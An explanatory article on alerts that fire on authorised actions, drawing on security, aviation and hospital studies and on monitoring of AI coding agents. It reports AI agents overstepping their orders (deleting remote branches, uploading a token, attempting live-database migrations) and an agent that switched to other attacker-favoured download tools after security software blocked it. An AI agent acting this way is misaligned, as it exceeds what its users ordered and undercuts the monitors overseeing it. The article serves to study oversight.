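# Safety alerts that fire on authorised actions: alert fatigue, operator trust and how to reduce false alarms without losing oversight

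## What it means for an alert to fire on an authorised action

A monitor is software that checks actions and raises an alert when one matches a rule or scores above a threshold. Companies run monitors to catch data theft, hospitals to catch dangerous prescriptions, airlines to warn pilots of trouble, and AI laboratories to stop AI agents from running destructive commands. The events these monitors are meant to catch are rare and severe, but much ordinary work looks like them. A monitor may therefore raise an alert on an authorised action, meaning one that someone with the authority has ordered or permitted. When this happens often, people give alerts less attention and respond to fewer of them, a decline that researchers call alert fatigue.

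### A migration at night

Suppose a company is moving its customer records to a new system. The head of IT tells an administrator to export the customer database at night, when few customers are using it, and to delete the old copy once the new one is in place. The administrator gives the job to an AI agent, a program that is given a goal in words and runs the necessary commands itself. During the night, the agent sends a large amount of personal data from the old system to an address that has never received any before, and shortly afterwards it deletes the original. The monitor raises an alert for data theft and sabotage, and a security analyst on the night shift has to decide how to respond.

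The administrator is the operator here, the person who orders or carries out the monitored action, even though the agent issues the commands. The analyst is the reviewer, who must answer the alert. The head of IT authorised the work but is probably asleep.

The monitor has not malfunctioned. Many security products learn what each user normally does and raise an alert on departures from it. Microsoft's *How to investigate anomaly detection alerts*, a guide to a product that watches activity in cloud services, describes one detection for an unusual number of storage or database deletions and another for an unusual number of file downloads. For both, the product typically spends seven days learning a new user's habits. A migration that a company carries out once in several years will hardly figure in a picture of normal behaviour built from ordinary weeks. Microsoft also names mass download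 and mass deletion among the signs to look for when investigating ransomware, and the migration involves both. (In June 2025 Microsoft began replacing these detections with a model that adapts without manual configuration, but the comparison with normal behaviour is still a fair picture of how such monitors work.)

The operator and the reviewer can also be the same person. This is common with AI agents, because many of them show a permission prompt, which asks a person to approve the agent's next action before it runs. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the default settings of the company's programming agent at the time required a developer to approve every file write and shell command. In auto mode, a classifier, which is a model trained to sort actions, instead checks each action before it runs for signs of destruction, such as the deletion of many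 files at once. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, the classifier had replaced the prompts by default on several subscription plans, but customers on the enterprise plan and the programming interface still had to opt in. So the night's deletion might have to pass two monitors, one checking the agent's command before it runs and another watching the database from the cloud provider's side.

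### Four outcomes and three rates

Any action a monitor watches is either harmful or harmless, and the monitor either raises an alert on it or does not. That gives four outcomes, and the letters below stand for the number of times each occurs over some period.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful action** | A: caught | B: missed |
| **Harmless action** | C: needless alert | D: rightly left alone |

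Three rates follow from these counts:

- The detection rate is the share of harmful actions that raise an alert, A / (A + B).
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that raise an alert, C / (C + D).
- Precision is the share of alerts that point to a harmful action, A / (A + C).

The share of alerts that are needless is C / (A + C), or one minus precision. It is easily confused with the false-positive rate, but the two can differ widely, depending on the base rate. The base rate is the share of all watched actions that are harmful, or (A + B) / (A + B + C + D). When harmful actions are rare enough, even a small false-positive rate produces far more needless alerts than real ones.

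The analyst and the administrator in the example care about different rates. Precision matters most to the analyst from hour to hour, because it is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. The administrator is affected by how often harmless work triggers an alert. The overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to this because it averages over every harmless action in the company, and most of those are routine, like opening a file. The rate for database migrations alone could be close to one, so a monitor with a low overall rate may still flag a few administrators nearly every time they do their assigned work.

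The company also cannot calculate all three rates from its alert queue alone. The queue gives A and C, and therefore precision, but these figures are accurate only if reviewers label the alerts correctly. The missed actions in B produce no alerts, so the company has to measure the detection rate another way, such as by running deliberate tests.

### False alarms and benign triggers

There are two kinds of needless alert in C. A false alarm reports an event that did not happen. For example, the monitor reports that a database was deleted when the administrator only renamed it. A benign trigger correctly reports an event that turns out to be legitimate. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) took this term from a security worker they interviewed for *99% False Positives*. The migration alert is a benign trigger because the export and the deletion both happened, provided that nothing else was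 wrong.

What counts as "the event" is partly a matter of convention, but it seems best to define it as the activity the monitor can observe, not the motive implied by the alert's title. An alert titled "theft" can then be a benign trigger even when there was no theft, as long as the observed activity took place. Otherwise, giving the same alert a more dramatic title would change it from a benign trigger to a false alarm.

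False alarms and benign triggers need different fixes. An engineer can fix a false alarm by correcting the rule or its data, without weakening the monitor. A benign trigger has no such error to correct. A thief with the administrator's password would export and delete the same database with much the same commands, so a rule that exempted the migration based on its commands would also exempt the theft. Telling the migration from the theft requires information from outside the action, namely who ordered it and exactly what they ordered.

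Aviation rules make a similar distinction. A rule set out by the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), requires designers of cockpit alerts to minimise the effects of "false and nuisance alerts". They must prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts. They must also let the crew suppress the attention-getting part of an alert that is caused by a failure of the alerting function and interferes with flying the aircraft safely.

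Microsoft's security products label alerts on authorised actions inconsistently. Microsoft's *View and Manage security alerts*, which covers a product that watches user accounts, has the clearest wording. It defines a false positive as a false alarm, "meaning the activity didn't happen", and a benign true positive as an action that is real but not malicious, such as a penetration test (an attack that a company commissions on itself to find weaknesses). Microsoft's wider Defender suite uses the label "Informational, expected activity" for alerts that are technically accurate but reflect normal behaviour or a simulated attack. Microsoft's instructions for whole incidents also apply this label to unusual behaviour that a company expects from trusted applications and users, which fits the migration well. Sentinel, which gathers alerts from many sources, lets the reviewer close an incident as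 "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" or as "False Positive, incorrect alert logic", according to a post by Microsoft.

Microsoft says the labels should stay separate because reviewers generally do not want to see a false positive again. They will also generally want to ignore an alert on expected activity, but should still expect that alert in future when a real attacker does something similar.

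Other guidance separates accurate alerts on legitimate activity from false positives less clearly. In Microsoft's *Alert classification playbooks*, reviewers of email alerts can choose only true positive or false positive, so they must record an accurate alert on legitimate activity as a false positive. In the cloud product, a benign true positive is an alert on suspicious but not malicious activity, such as an "authorized suspicious action", while a false positive is an alert on nonmalicious activity. These definitions overlap because an authorised penetration test fits both. The overlap affects Microsoft's guide to individual alerts, which assigns the following labels to steps that a reviewer has confirmed as legitimate and that might all belong to one migration.

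| Step in the migration | Label if legitimate |
|---|---|
| Creating an unusual number of virtual machines (computers simulated in software) for the new system | Benign true positive |
| Downloading an unusual number of files | False positive |
| Deleting an unusual number of databases or storage units | False positive |
| Deleting an unusual number of old virtual machines | Benign true positive |
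| Switching off the old system's activity log | False positive |

It is hard to see a principle behind these labels. The recommended response in every row is to dismiss the alert, so the analyst on shift may not care which label it gets, but whoever later counts the labels should. A report that the deletion rule produced only false positives all year looks like a reason to weaken the rule, even though its alerts may have described every deletion accurately. Published figures for "false positives" in security are ambiguous in the same way, so a reader has to check whether they include alerts on events that never happened or alerts on authorised actions.

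### Why "authorised" does not mean "safe"

Under Microsoft's guide, the reviewer dismisses the alert for the database deletion after confirming that the administrator was authorised to carry it out. This is an understandable working rule for a busy night, but it establishes only whether the action was authorised, while the monitor is there to prevent harm. An administrator who exports some records for a test without asking anyone has acted without authorisation but may have done no damage. Harmful actions that appear to be authorised are more worrying, and they can arise in at least three ways.

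The order may be mistaken. The head of IT may have named the wrong database, or scheduled the deletion without making sure that anyone had opened the new copy first. The customer records are then lost even though everyone acted within their authority. In the table of outcomes, this alert belongs under A, as a harmful action caught, but a reviewer who asks only whether the administrator had permission will file it under C.

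The account may be stolen. An account name and password are only indirect evidence of who is using the account. An intruder's deletion is unauthorised, even though it appears under the name of someone who could have been authorised to make it. Microsoft's guide clearly has this case in view, since for most of its alerts the sign of a true positive is that no legitimate user performed the activity, and the usual advice is to suspend the user and reset the password. For mass deletions it also advises contacting the user to confirm the activity, and for deleted files it suggests an automated message to the user and the user's manager. Including the manager is sensible because an intruder who controls the administrator's account may also answer messages sent to it. A planned migration gives such an intruder cover, because everybody expects a large export that night.

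The action may also go beyond the order. Human administrators overstep too, but AI agents have made the problem more pressing because they choose many of the steps themselves. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents with its own agents. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work in a shared store of code. Another agent uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and another attempted migrations against a live production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, with the model taking initiative that the user had not intended. These examples show that agents do this, but not how often. In the night migration, the agent might delete the old database as ordered, then mistake the backups for more old copies and delete those too. Although the administrator is real and the migration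 is on the calendar, nobody ordered the agent to delete the backups.

These failures call for different checks. To catch a stolen account, the company has to establish who is acting. To catch an overreaching agent, it has to compare each action with the wording of the order. This is easier with an authorisation record that the monitor can check, listing who allowed what, on which system and until when. The time limit is useful because, as Microsoft observes of Sentinel, maintenance work can set off alerts that would be true incidents outside the maintenance period (though Microsoft calls these alerts "false positives" too). A mistaken order is harder to catch because the action matches the record. If the head of IT orders the deletion of the wrong database, the record will contain that order, and an agent that follows it exactly will delete the wrong database. Only a person who knows what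 the order was meant to achieve, or a check on the state of the new copy, is likely to catch the mistake.

### Two kinds of trust

An alert on authorised work affects two kinds of trust. One is the operator's trust in the monitor, meaning the belief that its alerts are worth stopping for. The other is the organisation's trust in the operator, which shows in how much the operator is allowed to do without asking anyone.

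The organisation usually expresses its trust through settings. Microsoft, for example, suggests that a company put security analysts who deliberately set off certain alerts into a group and exclude that group from the policy. This is a standing exception, a lasting rule that stops a monitor from alerting on a named action, program or person. An emergency override is a more conditional form of trust, which lets the operator proceed past a block at once but requires the reason to be recorded and reviewed later. Either can spare the administrator a suspended account halfway through a migration, when the data is in neither system. But a standing exception for the administrator's account covers anyone using it, including a thief, and anything an agent does through it.

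The operator's trust in the monitor affects oversight as well as comfort. When the analyst rings about the deletion, the administrator is often the only person awake who can tell whether the agent has done what the head of IT asked. Checking takes a few minutes with the list of deleted items. An administrator who has answered the same call after every authorised job, and has never found anything wrong, may well say "yes, that's us" without looking at the list, and so miss that the agent has also deleted the backups.

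## Finding out why the alert fired

A phone call confirming that the action was authorised doesn't explain why the alert fired, and the same alert will probably fire at the next migration. The company needs to know the cause because each cause calls for a different fix, and the wrong fix can make things worse. For example, if the alert fired because nobody had told the security team about the migration, loosening the deletion rule would still leave the team uninformed and would make a real theft harder to catch.

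Four causes account for most alerts on authorised work. The rule may check the act but not the permission behind it. The permission may never have reached the monitor or the people who run it. Attackers may use the same tools and accounts as administrators, so a rule based on commands cannot tell them apart. Harmful acts may be so rare that even an accurate rule mostly flags harmless ones. These causes can overlap, and the first three may all have contributed to the alert on the night migration.

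### Five questions to ask

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the reported event happen? | Go on to question 2. | This is a false alarm. Correct the rule or its data. |
| 2. Did someone with the authority order exactly this action? | Go on to question 3. | This may be a real incident. Respond to it before diagnosing anything. |
| 3. Did the people who run the monitor know about the order beforehand? | The rule checks the act but not the permission. | The authorisation never reached the monitor. |
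| 4. Would an intruder doing the same thing have set off the same alert? | Attackers share the administrators' tools or accounts. Do not exempt the command. | Narrow the rule to whatever would have differed. |
| 5. Are the rule's needless alerts scattered over many kinds of work? | Harmful acts are rare, and the rule is flagging a small share of everything else. | A few jobs cause most of the alerts. Ask question 3 about each of them. |

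Before the alert is safe to close, the analyst on shift has to establish whether the event happened and whether anyone ordered it. The other three questions can wait for whoever maintains the rules, who should ask all of them because an alert can have more than one cause.

It is easy to skip checking whether the event happened when the operator is friendly and the work is familiar. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a customer that sells a "drop table", which the analyst took to be a folding side table. "Drop table" is also a database command that deletes a table, so every sale set off an alert for an attack on the database. Nobody had sent the database that command. The rule treated ordinary text as a command, so no record of permissions would have prevented the alert. The analyst thought the rule was poor but could not switch it off, because it was also meant to catch real attacks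 of that kind.

The word "exactly" in question 2 matters most with AI agents. When a developer asks an agent to install a program, the agent chooses the method and may choose one the developer would have refused.

### The rule checks the act but not the permission

A typical rule uses the account, command, system, amount of data and time recorded in the log. The order for the migration is in an email or somebody's memory of a meeting, so a reviewer has to look for it outside the log.

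Alahmadi and colleagues studied how reviewers find out why an alert fired. They surveyed 20 people working in security operations centres, the teams that answer an organisation's security alerts, and then interviewed 21 people in seven such centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often report security events that didn't happen, and two disagreed. Fifteen agreed that keeping up with network changes is difficult but necessary for diagnosing an alert, and one disagreed.

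When the interviewers asked what a "false positive" was, analysts distinguished false alarms from benign triggers, and the researchers concluded that benign triggers made up most of the total. Some of the 14 who complained about false reports in the survey may therefore have been complaining about accurate alerts. The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's description of the alerts at one centre, not a measurement. Other estimates varied widely, with one survey respondent reporting one real threat per 100 alerts investigated and another reporting 50 in 200. The researchers recruited participants through senior contacts rather than at random, and five of the seven centres sold monitoring to outside customers. The study is therefore weak evidence of how common each kind of alert is, though it is good evidence of how analysts reason about them.

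In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) worked with the nine-person security team of a University of Illinois supercomputing centre that has more than 17,000 active users. They obtained 115.6 million alerts that the centre's network monitor raised between April 2018 and July 2022, and sorted the 14.4 million from December 2020 onwards by cause.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
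|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attempted attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.37% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 48.91% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.72% |

The researchers went through every category of alert with two of the centre's analysts and counted as benign triggers only those with clear evidence of a legitimate explanation. The true share may therefore be higher than 49%. But the benign triggers also include about 2.6 million notices that the monitor's own logging had failed, which are not alerts on authorised actions.

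The closest match to the migration is security testing. Outside firms that the centre hired to test its defences set off 2.7 million alerts, and its own scheduled scans set off another 195,000. Together these made up about a fifth of the alerts the researchers sorted. The answer to question 3 is yes, because the team had arranged this work and could later identify it by its source addresses, but the rules lacked this information. The fix is to give the rule an authorisation record to check, which is harder than it sounds and is covered in a later section.

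These figures cover only network alerts from a single research centre with an unusually open network. A bank with strict firewalls might have a very different mix.

### The authorisation never reached the monitor

Sometimes the reviewers don't know about the change that set off an alert. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a sudden flood of ICMP traffic, the short messages that machines use to test and report on network connections. The networking team, who sat next to the analysts, could not explain it either. Somebody had installed a new security tool on the network and, the analyst said, "nobody had told us". An interviewee at a firm that monitors other companies' networks said that some customers discover a change to their own servers only when the analysts ask about it.

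Even in a small security team, one member can run an authorised test without the others knowing. The most persistent "attacker" that Yang and colleagues found, active on 573 days, was a scanner outside the network. A member of the security team had set it up to test the centre's automatic blocking but had not documented it. The researchers counted whatever the automatic system blocked as a failed attack, so their 27% for attempted attacks includes some authorised testing. They also found 384 addresses inside the centre that had set off scanning alerts for no obvious reason. Some were legitimate scanners that other units of the institution had set up without properly informing the security team.

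The best-known case of a notice that failed to arrive comes from nuclear early warning. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a Trident, a nuclear missile that the US Navy launches from submarines. According to the London policy institute Chatham House, Norway's foreign ministry had written to neighbouring countries, including Russia, on 21 December 1994. The letter gave the launch site, the areas where parts of the rocket should fall, and a launch window from 15 January to 10 February. (Norway was informing Russia and not asking its permission, so the parallel with an authorised action is imperfect.)

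Accounts differ on what happened to the letter. Chatham House describes its receipt by the relevant Russian authorities as "highly contested". One version blames an error at the Russian foreign ministry, while another says the letter was lost in the post. In *Alexander Pikayev*, a PBS Frontline interview with a Russian expert on non-proliferation, Pikayev said the information disappeared somewhere between the foreign and defence ministries or inside the defence ministry. A history by the US military's European Command (EUCOM) reports that Russia had been told about the launch but that the information did not reach the radar technicians. The accounts agree that the radar crews did not have the notice. That is probably right, though few primary documents are public and the later accounts may partly repeat one another.

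It is much less certain how far the alarm then went. Many Western accounts say President Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase and had minutes to decide whether to retaliate, and Yeltsin himself claimed that week to have used it. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares these accounts with Russian ones and includes an interview with Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces. Podvig thought it highly unlikely that the alarm reached Yeltsin, and found it plausible that the briefcase scene was staged for Yeltsin the next day. He rated the danger at three out of ten. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, a policy memo written ten years after the event, notes that the details of the response had never been officially disclosed. The launch is decent evidence that a notice can be sent without reaching the people watching the screen, but it does little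 to show that the lapse nearly started a war.

When Norway made a similar launch in January 1999, it again notified Russia. A spokesman for Russia's missile forces announced matter-of-factly that their sensors had detected the rocket and confirmed that it posed no threat (Jamestown Foundation, 1999). This does not show that the notice was the reason for the calm response, since by then the Russians also had the experience of 1995.

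To diagnose a failure like this, someone has to trace who sent the notice, who received it, and whether that person passed it on before the event. They should also check whether the last recipient could have matched the notice to the alert. Norway's window was nearly four weeks long, so even a crew with the letter on the desk would have had to recognise the rocket by its launch site and path. A calendar entry reading "database migration, January" has the same weakness, because the night analyst cannot tell from it whether tonight's deletion is the planned one. The fix should be made at the point where the notice stopped or became too vague to use. In the Norwegian case, the radar had by most accounts worked properly, so adjusting it would have fixed nothing.

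### Attackers use the same tools and accounts

Even if the order reaches the monitor on time, an intruder may be able to do the same thing in the same way. Security specialists say attackers are "living off the land" when they use the legitimate programs already on a machine instead of bringing their own. Wu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cutting the Fuse* that this defeats tools that rank alerts by how unusual each event is, because the attacker's commands are statistically ordinary.

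User accounts cause the same problem. Yang and colleagues examined the 11 successful attacks on the supercomputing centre during the four years of alerts. In seven, the attacker got in through an existing account. The network monitor missed four attacks, all among those seven. It generally caught the others through noisy behaviour after the break-in, such as scanning other machines or guessing passwords. It gave no useful alert when an intruder with a valid account took a small amount of data or sent a few phishing emails. The centre's researchers log in from all over the world, so a login from abroad was little evidence of an attack. Eleven attacks are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that narrowing a rule to avoid flagging honest administrators can also let through an intruder who behaves like them.

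There may be a partial solution. Wu and colleagues argue that an attacker can easily fake a file name but would find it harder to fake the chain of steps by which one program starts another, opens a file and contacts an outside address. In the data they examined, the chains from different attacks resembled one another and differed from those of ordinary work. Comparing these chains should help against an intruder who has to break in and look around first, but it would probably help less against a thief who has the administrator's password on the night of the migration and only needs to follow the plan.

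AI coding agents have made the overlap larger. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined actions by agents such as Claude Code, Cursor and Codex that the security company's rules had blocked on customers' Windows machines over seven days in June 2026. Counted by machine, 56.2% of these blocks came from rules against stealing stored credentials, and 28.8% from rules against suspicious ways of running programs.

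In one case, Codex tried to download the installer for the programming language Python from its official website, using a Windows tool for managing certificates. Attackers often use this tool to fetch files, and Sophos' software blocked the attempt. The agent tried several variations over about ten minutes, then switched to another Windows download tool that attackers favour, which the software also blocked. Sophos observes that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but harmless agents now do it routinely.

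Many of the credential alerts came from a rule against decrypting the login data that a browser stores. An add-on that lets agents operate a web browser does this as part of its normal work. Sophos judged the example it showed to be almost certainly benign but still thought the rule was right to fire. It had adjusted another rule, more than five years old, that had begun to fire on the way agents format their commands. Treating the two rules differently seems sensible, because decrypted login data is dangerous whoever holds it, while odd formatting does no damage in itself.

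Sophos's first-hand evidence is useful but has gaps. Its report gives shares, not totals, so readers cannot calculate how often agents trigger alerts. Sophos also inferred from context that the activity was benign, and does not report asking the developers what they had told the agents to do. In one example, Cursor tried to place a script in the Windows startup folder, and Sophos could not confirm what the script was for.

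Elastic, another security company, described a harder case from 23 July 2026. On a developer's Mac, a Claude Code session started commands that sent a username and password to a temporary public web address and collected figures on spending. The session also opened a tunnel that exposed a program on the laptop to the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. Claude Code was running with a setting that skips permission prompts, so the developer was less likely to have approved each step. This activity is consistent with either a developer who wanted to reach a private dashboard from elsewhere or an intruder setting up lasting access. Elastic did not rule out either explanation, and advised against closing such alerts automatically just because a trusted coding agent started the commands.

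In Elastic's case the diagnosis stops at question 2. Technical data can show that the tunnel existed and which program opened it, but only the developer, or a record the developer made beforehand, can show whether anyone wanted it.

### Harmful acts are rare

The last cause would remain even if every rule were well written and every notice arrived. Suppose a company's staff and programs take 100,000 privileged actions a day (actions that require special rights, such as exporting a database), and one of them is harmful. The monitor flags 99% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones.

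- Alerts on harmful actions: 1 × 0.99 = 0.99 a day.
- Alerts on harmless actions: 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 a day.
- Precision: 0.99 / (0.99 + 999.99) ≈ 0.001, or about 0.1%.
- Review time at ten minutes an alert: about 10,010 minutes, or 167 hours a day.

The company would need 21 people reviewing alerts for eight hours a day to find one harmful action. Wu and colleagues estimate from experience that a team of ten can process about 300 alerts a day, which would leave more than two-thirds of the company's alerts unanswered.

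It helps to see which of the numbers matters. Each row below changes one of them and leaves the rest as they were.

| Change | Needless alerts a day | Precision | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 167 hours |
| Ten harmful actions a day | 1,000 | 1% | 168 hours |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 100 | 1% | 17 hours |
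| False-positive rate falls to 0.001% | 1 | 50% | 20 minutes |

Perfect detection changes almost nothing. The false-positive rate has to fall to one in 100,000 before even half the alerts are real.

The argument is old in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that produces a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten entries. With perfect detection and a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of the alerts would be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% would lower that share only to 58%. Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor, and doubted that designers could get it as low as one in 100,000 while still detecting most intrusions.

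Axelsson acknowledged that these inputs were subjective. The result also depends on what counts as one action. If the monitor groups a thousand deletions by the same job into a single alert, the reviewer has one alert to answer and not a thousand, although no rule has become more accurate. But the basic point does not depend on the exact figures, and the Illinois data fit it. Only three successful attacks fell in the period for which Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts, while the monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. On the day that someone used an internal account to mine cryptocurrency, one alert out of 24,921 concerned it. (The 0.01% in their table is a share of alerts and not of attacks. One noisy break-in produced 1,101 of the 1,114 alerts on successful attacks, so a quieter intruder would have made the share far smaller.)

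Writing the same calculation in odds makes it easier to see how rarity combines with the other causes. Before any alert, the odds that a given action is harmful are 1 to 99,999. An alert multiplies those odds by the detection rate divided by the false-positive rate, here 99% / 1% = 99. The odds are then about 1 to 1,010, so harm is still very unlikely.

If the deletion rule fires on nearly every database migration, whether an administrator or a thief is behind it, then both rates for migrations are close to one, and so is the multiplier. The alert therefore barely changes the odds. It may still be useful because it prompts someone to ask who ordered the work, but nearly all the information about who was behind the migration comes from the answer.

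Rarity explains why most of the analyst's queue is harmless, but not why the migration alert fired, since the rule would flag nearly every migration even if thefts were common. To tell the two problems apart, whoever maintains the rule can count a few months of its needless alerts by job, account and program. At the Illinois centre, one burst of outside security testing in early 2022, related to a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, produced about a sixth of all the alerts that the researchers sorted. A cluster like that points to a missing or undelivered permission. If the needless alerts are instead spread thinly over thousands of unrelated actions, a missing permission is not the cause, and the company can add a second check or raise the threshold for an alert. How far to raise it depends on how the harm from a missed attack compares with the harm from a needless alert.

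## Measuring what the alerts cost people

To compare a missed attack with a needless alert, the company has to know how much harm a needless alert does. The analyst's time is the easiest part to measure, but it may be a small part of the total. Suppose the monitor suspends the administrator's account at 1:10 in the morning, halfway through the migration. The analyst is busy with another alert until 1:35, then spends ten minutes on this one, including a call to the administrator. The colleague who can restore the account does so at 2:05. By then the migration has been stopped for 55 minutes and may no longer finish before customers need the system.

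Alerts burden reviewers and operators in different ways. Reviewers lose time, and after many needless alerts they may respond more slowly or dismiss alerts out of habit. Operators lose time while they wait, and they may also feel accused or look for ways around the monitor. The two burdens are worth measuring separately because a company can easily reduce one by increasing the other. If it replaces the analyst's call with a permission prompt, the security team's workload falls, but only because the administrator now does the reviewing.

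### The reviewer's time

A ticketing system can record when an analyst opened and closed each alert, but the time between is a poor measure of work because it includes interruptions such as meal breaks. A few long investigations can also skew the average, so the company should look at the median and the slowest tenth of alerts as well.

Watching people respond to a sample of alerts helps to correct the log. Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018), in *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, observed prescribers on three cardiology wards of an English hospital and interviewed them afterwards. The prescribers overrode 69% of the 199 alerts observed. An observer can see whether someone reads an alert before closing it, and ask why they closed it. But observation is slow, and people may read more carefully when someone is standing beside them.

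Response speed is harder to measure. The useful measure is how long analysts take to act on real alerts, because a slow answer to a needless one does no harm to security. Most alerts are needless, and few companies suffer enough real attacks to calculate this, so most would need to plant test alerts, which a later section covers.

### How people adjust to an unreliable alarm

Laboratory experiments can expose people to far more alarms than they would face in a quiet year at work. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none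 strategy.

Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is hard to justify. Suppose 25 of 100 alarms are real, and a person who can't tell which ones answers 25 of the 100. That person will answer about six of the real alarms and ignore about 19. If the real alarms matter enough to justify answering all 100, it would be better to answer them all, and if they don't, it would be better to answer none. Answering only some makes sense only if the person can tell which alarms are more likely to be real.

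This result can't be applied directly to the analyst's queue. In the previous section's worked example, only 0.1% of alerts were real, far below anything Bliss and colleagues tested, and an analyst usually has to close every alert. Analysts may therefore adjust by closing alerts without much thought, in which case the log would still show a response to every alert.

An alarm also affects what people do while it is silent. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguished between compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance, which is taking no action when it is silent. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested that these might be separate kinds of trust. The analyst complies by looking into the deletion alert, and relies on the monitor by assuming that nothing is wrong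 on a night without alerts.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested whether false alarms reduce only compliance, people's readiness to respond to an alarm, and missed events reduce only reliance, their trust that silence means nothing is wrong. This seems plausible, since a monitor that sounds too often gives no reason to doubt its silence. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and it left that range 40 times over 80 trials. One group had no help, and each of the others had an automatic alarm.

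| Aid | Failures flagged | False alarms | Response time when a true alarm sounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 seconds (same trials, no alarm) |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.37 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.69 seconds |

The students with the false-alarm-prone aid took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm as those with the perfect aid, and longer than those with no aid. They still heeded the alarms, agreeing with 93% of the true ones, compared with 100% in the group whose aid missed failures but never raised a false alarm. Dixon and colleagues infer that the students were double-checking the gauge before they responded, but they still agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

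False alarms also reduced reliance. Before anything had gone wrong, the average error in keeping the target in place was 243 in the false-alarm group and no more than 131 in the groups with a perfect aid or no aid. Students in the false-alarm group were apparently still glancing at the gauge while the aid was silent, even though it never missed a failure. Misses seemed to reduce only reliance, since people responded to the miss-prone aid's alarms as fast as to the perfect aid's.

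If this carries over to the company, a noisy monitor takes some of the analyst's attention even between alerts. The experiment was small, though, with about eight students in each group, and the researchers told them beforehand which kind of error to expect. It also measured delays in seconds. An analyst who spends an extra two minutes reading the administrator's order is doing what the company wants, so a longer response time is a bad sign only if the analyst does nothing useful with it.

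### When a dismissal is a mistake

The analyst's dismissal rate is simple to calculate but can easily be misread. Hospitals have studied dismissals more closely than most organisations, because their prescribing software warns doctors about risky drugs and records what they do next. Here the doctor is both operator and reviewer, and "overriding" an alert means prescribing the drug anyway.

*Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* covers three years in which 1,718 prescribers set off 197,288 alerts of all kinds. Prescribers overrode 3,221 of the 4,120 alerts that concerned the patient's kidneys, or 78.2%. The override rate was higher among prescribers who had seen more of these alerts. The 544 prescribers who received 20 or fewer kidney alerts overrode 70% on average, while the 40 who received more than 20 overrode 90.5%. Those 40 received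 almost half the kidney alerts.

Repeated alerts wearing people down could explain this pattern, but so could other things. A doctor who prescribes the same drug to many patients with weak kidneys will see the alert often and may have good reason to override it each time, and we can't tell from these numbers whether overrides come from fatigue or good reason.

The researchers therefore reviewed the medical records for 289 overrides by 35 prescribers and judged only 85 (29.4%) to be appropriate. In most of the appropriate overrides, the patient's kidney function had temporarily dipped or fluctuated below the limit for the drug. These are benign triggers, since the measurement was correct and the prescription was still reasonable.

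*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* found nearly the opposite in a different hospital system. It examined 24,849 drug-interaction alerts from 2009 to 2011 in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. Prescribers accepted 40% of the alerts. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68.2% of them appropriate, even though the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. The rest exposed patients to a higher risk of harms such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

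*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review of 23 studies, found override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. The share of overrides that were appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%, which puts the kidney study at the very bottom. Even a very high override rate can be sensible. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, only 28 of the 382 alerts that the researchers reviewed, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant, so a careful doctor would have dismissed most of the others. (The researchers had deliberately picked alerts that doctors often overrode, so 7.3% is not the figure for the whole system.)

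The company should have a second person check a random sample of closed alerts and record how many the first reviewer should not have closed. People can make this judgement consistently, as raters in the 23 studies agreed very well when they judged the same overrides. The sample should be random because looking closely at chosen groups of prescribers, as the kidney and Harvard studies did, helps to find problems but does not give a reliable rate for all prescribers.

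### How closely people read permission prompts

A high approval rate can result from careful review as well as from habit. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, and took this as a sign that many of them click through by reflex. They may well do so, but if one command in a thousand were harmful, a developer who read every prompt and rejected every harmful command and no others would approve 99.9%.

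Anthropic adds that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they do push back when they have something to object to. Because a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command that lists the files in a folder, the difference between 3% and 39% may have little to do with attention.

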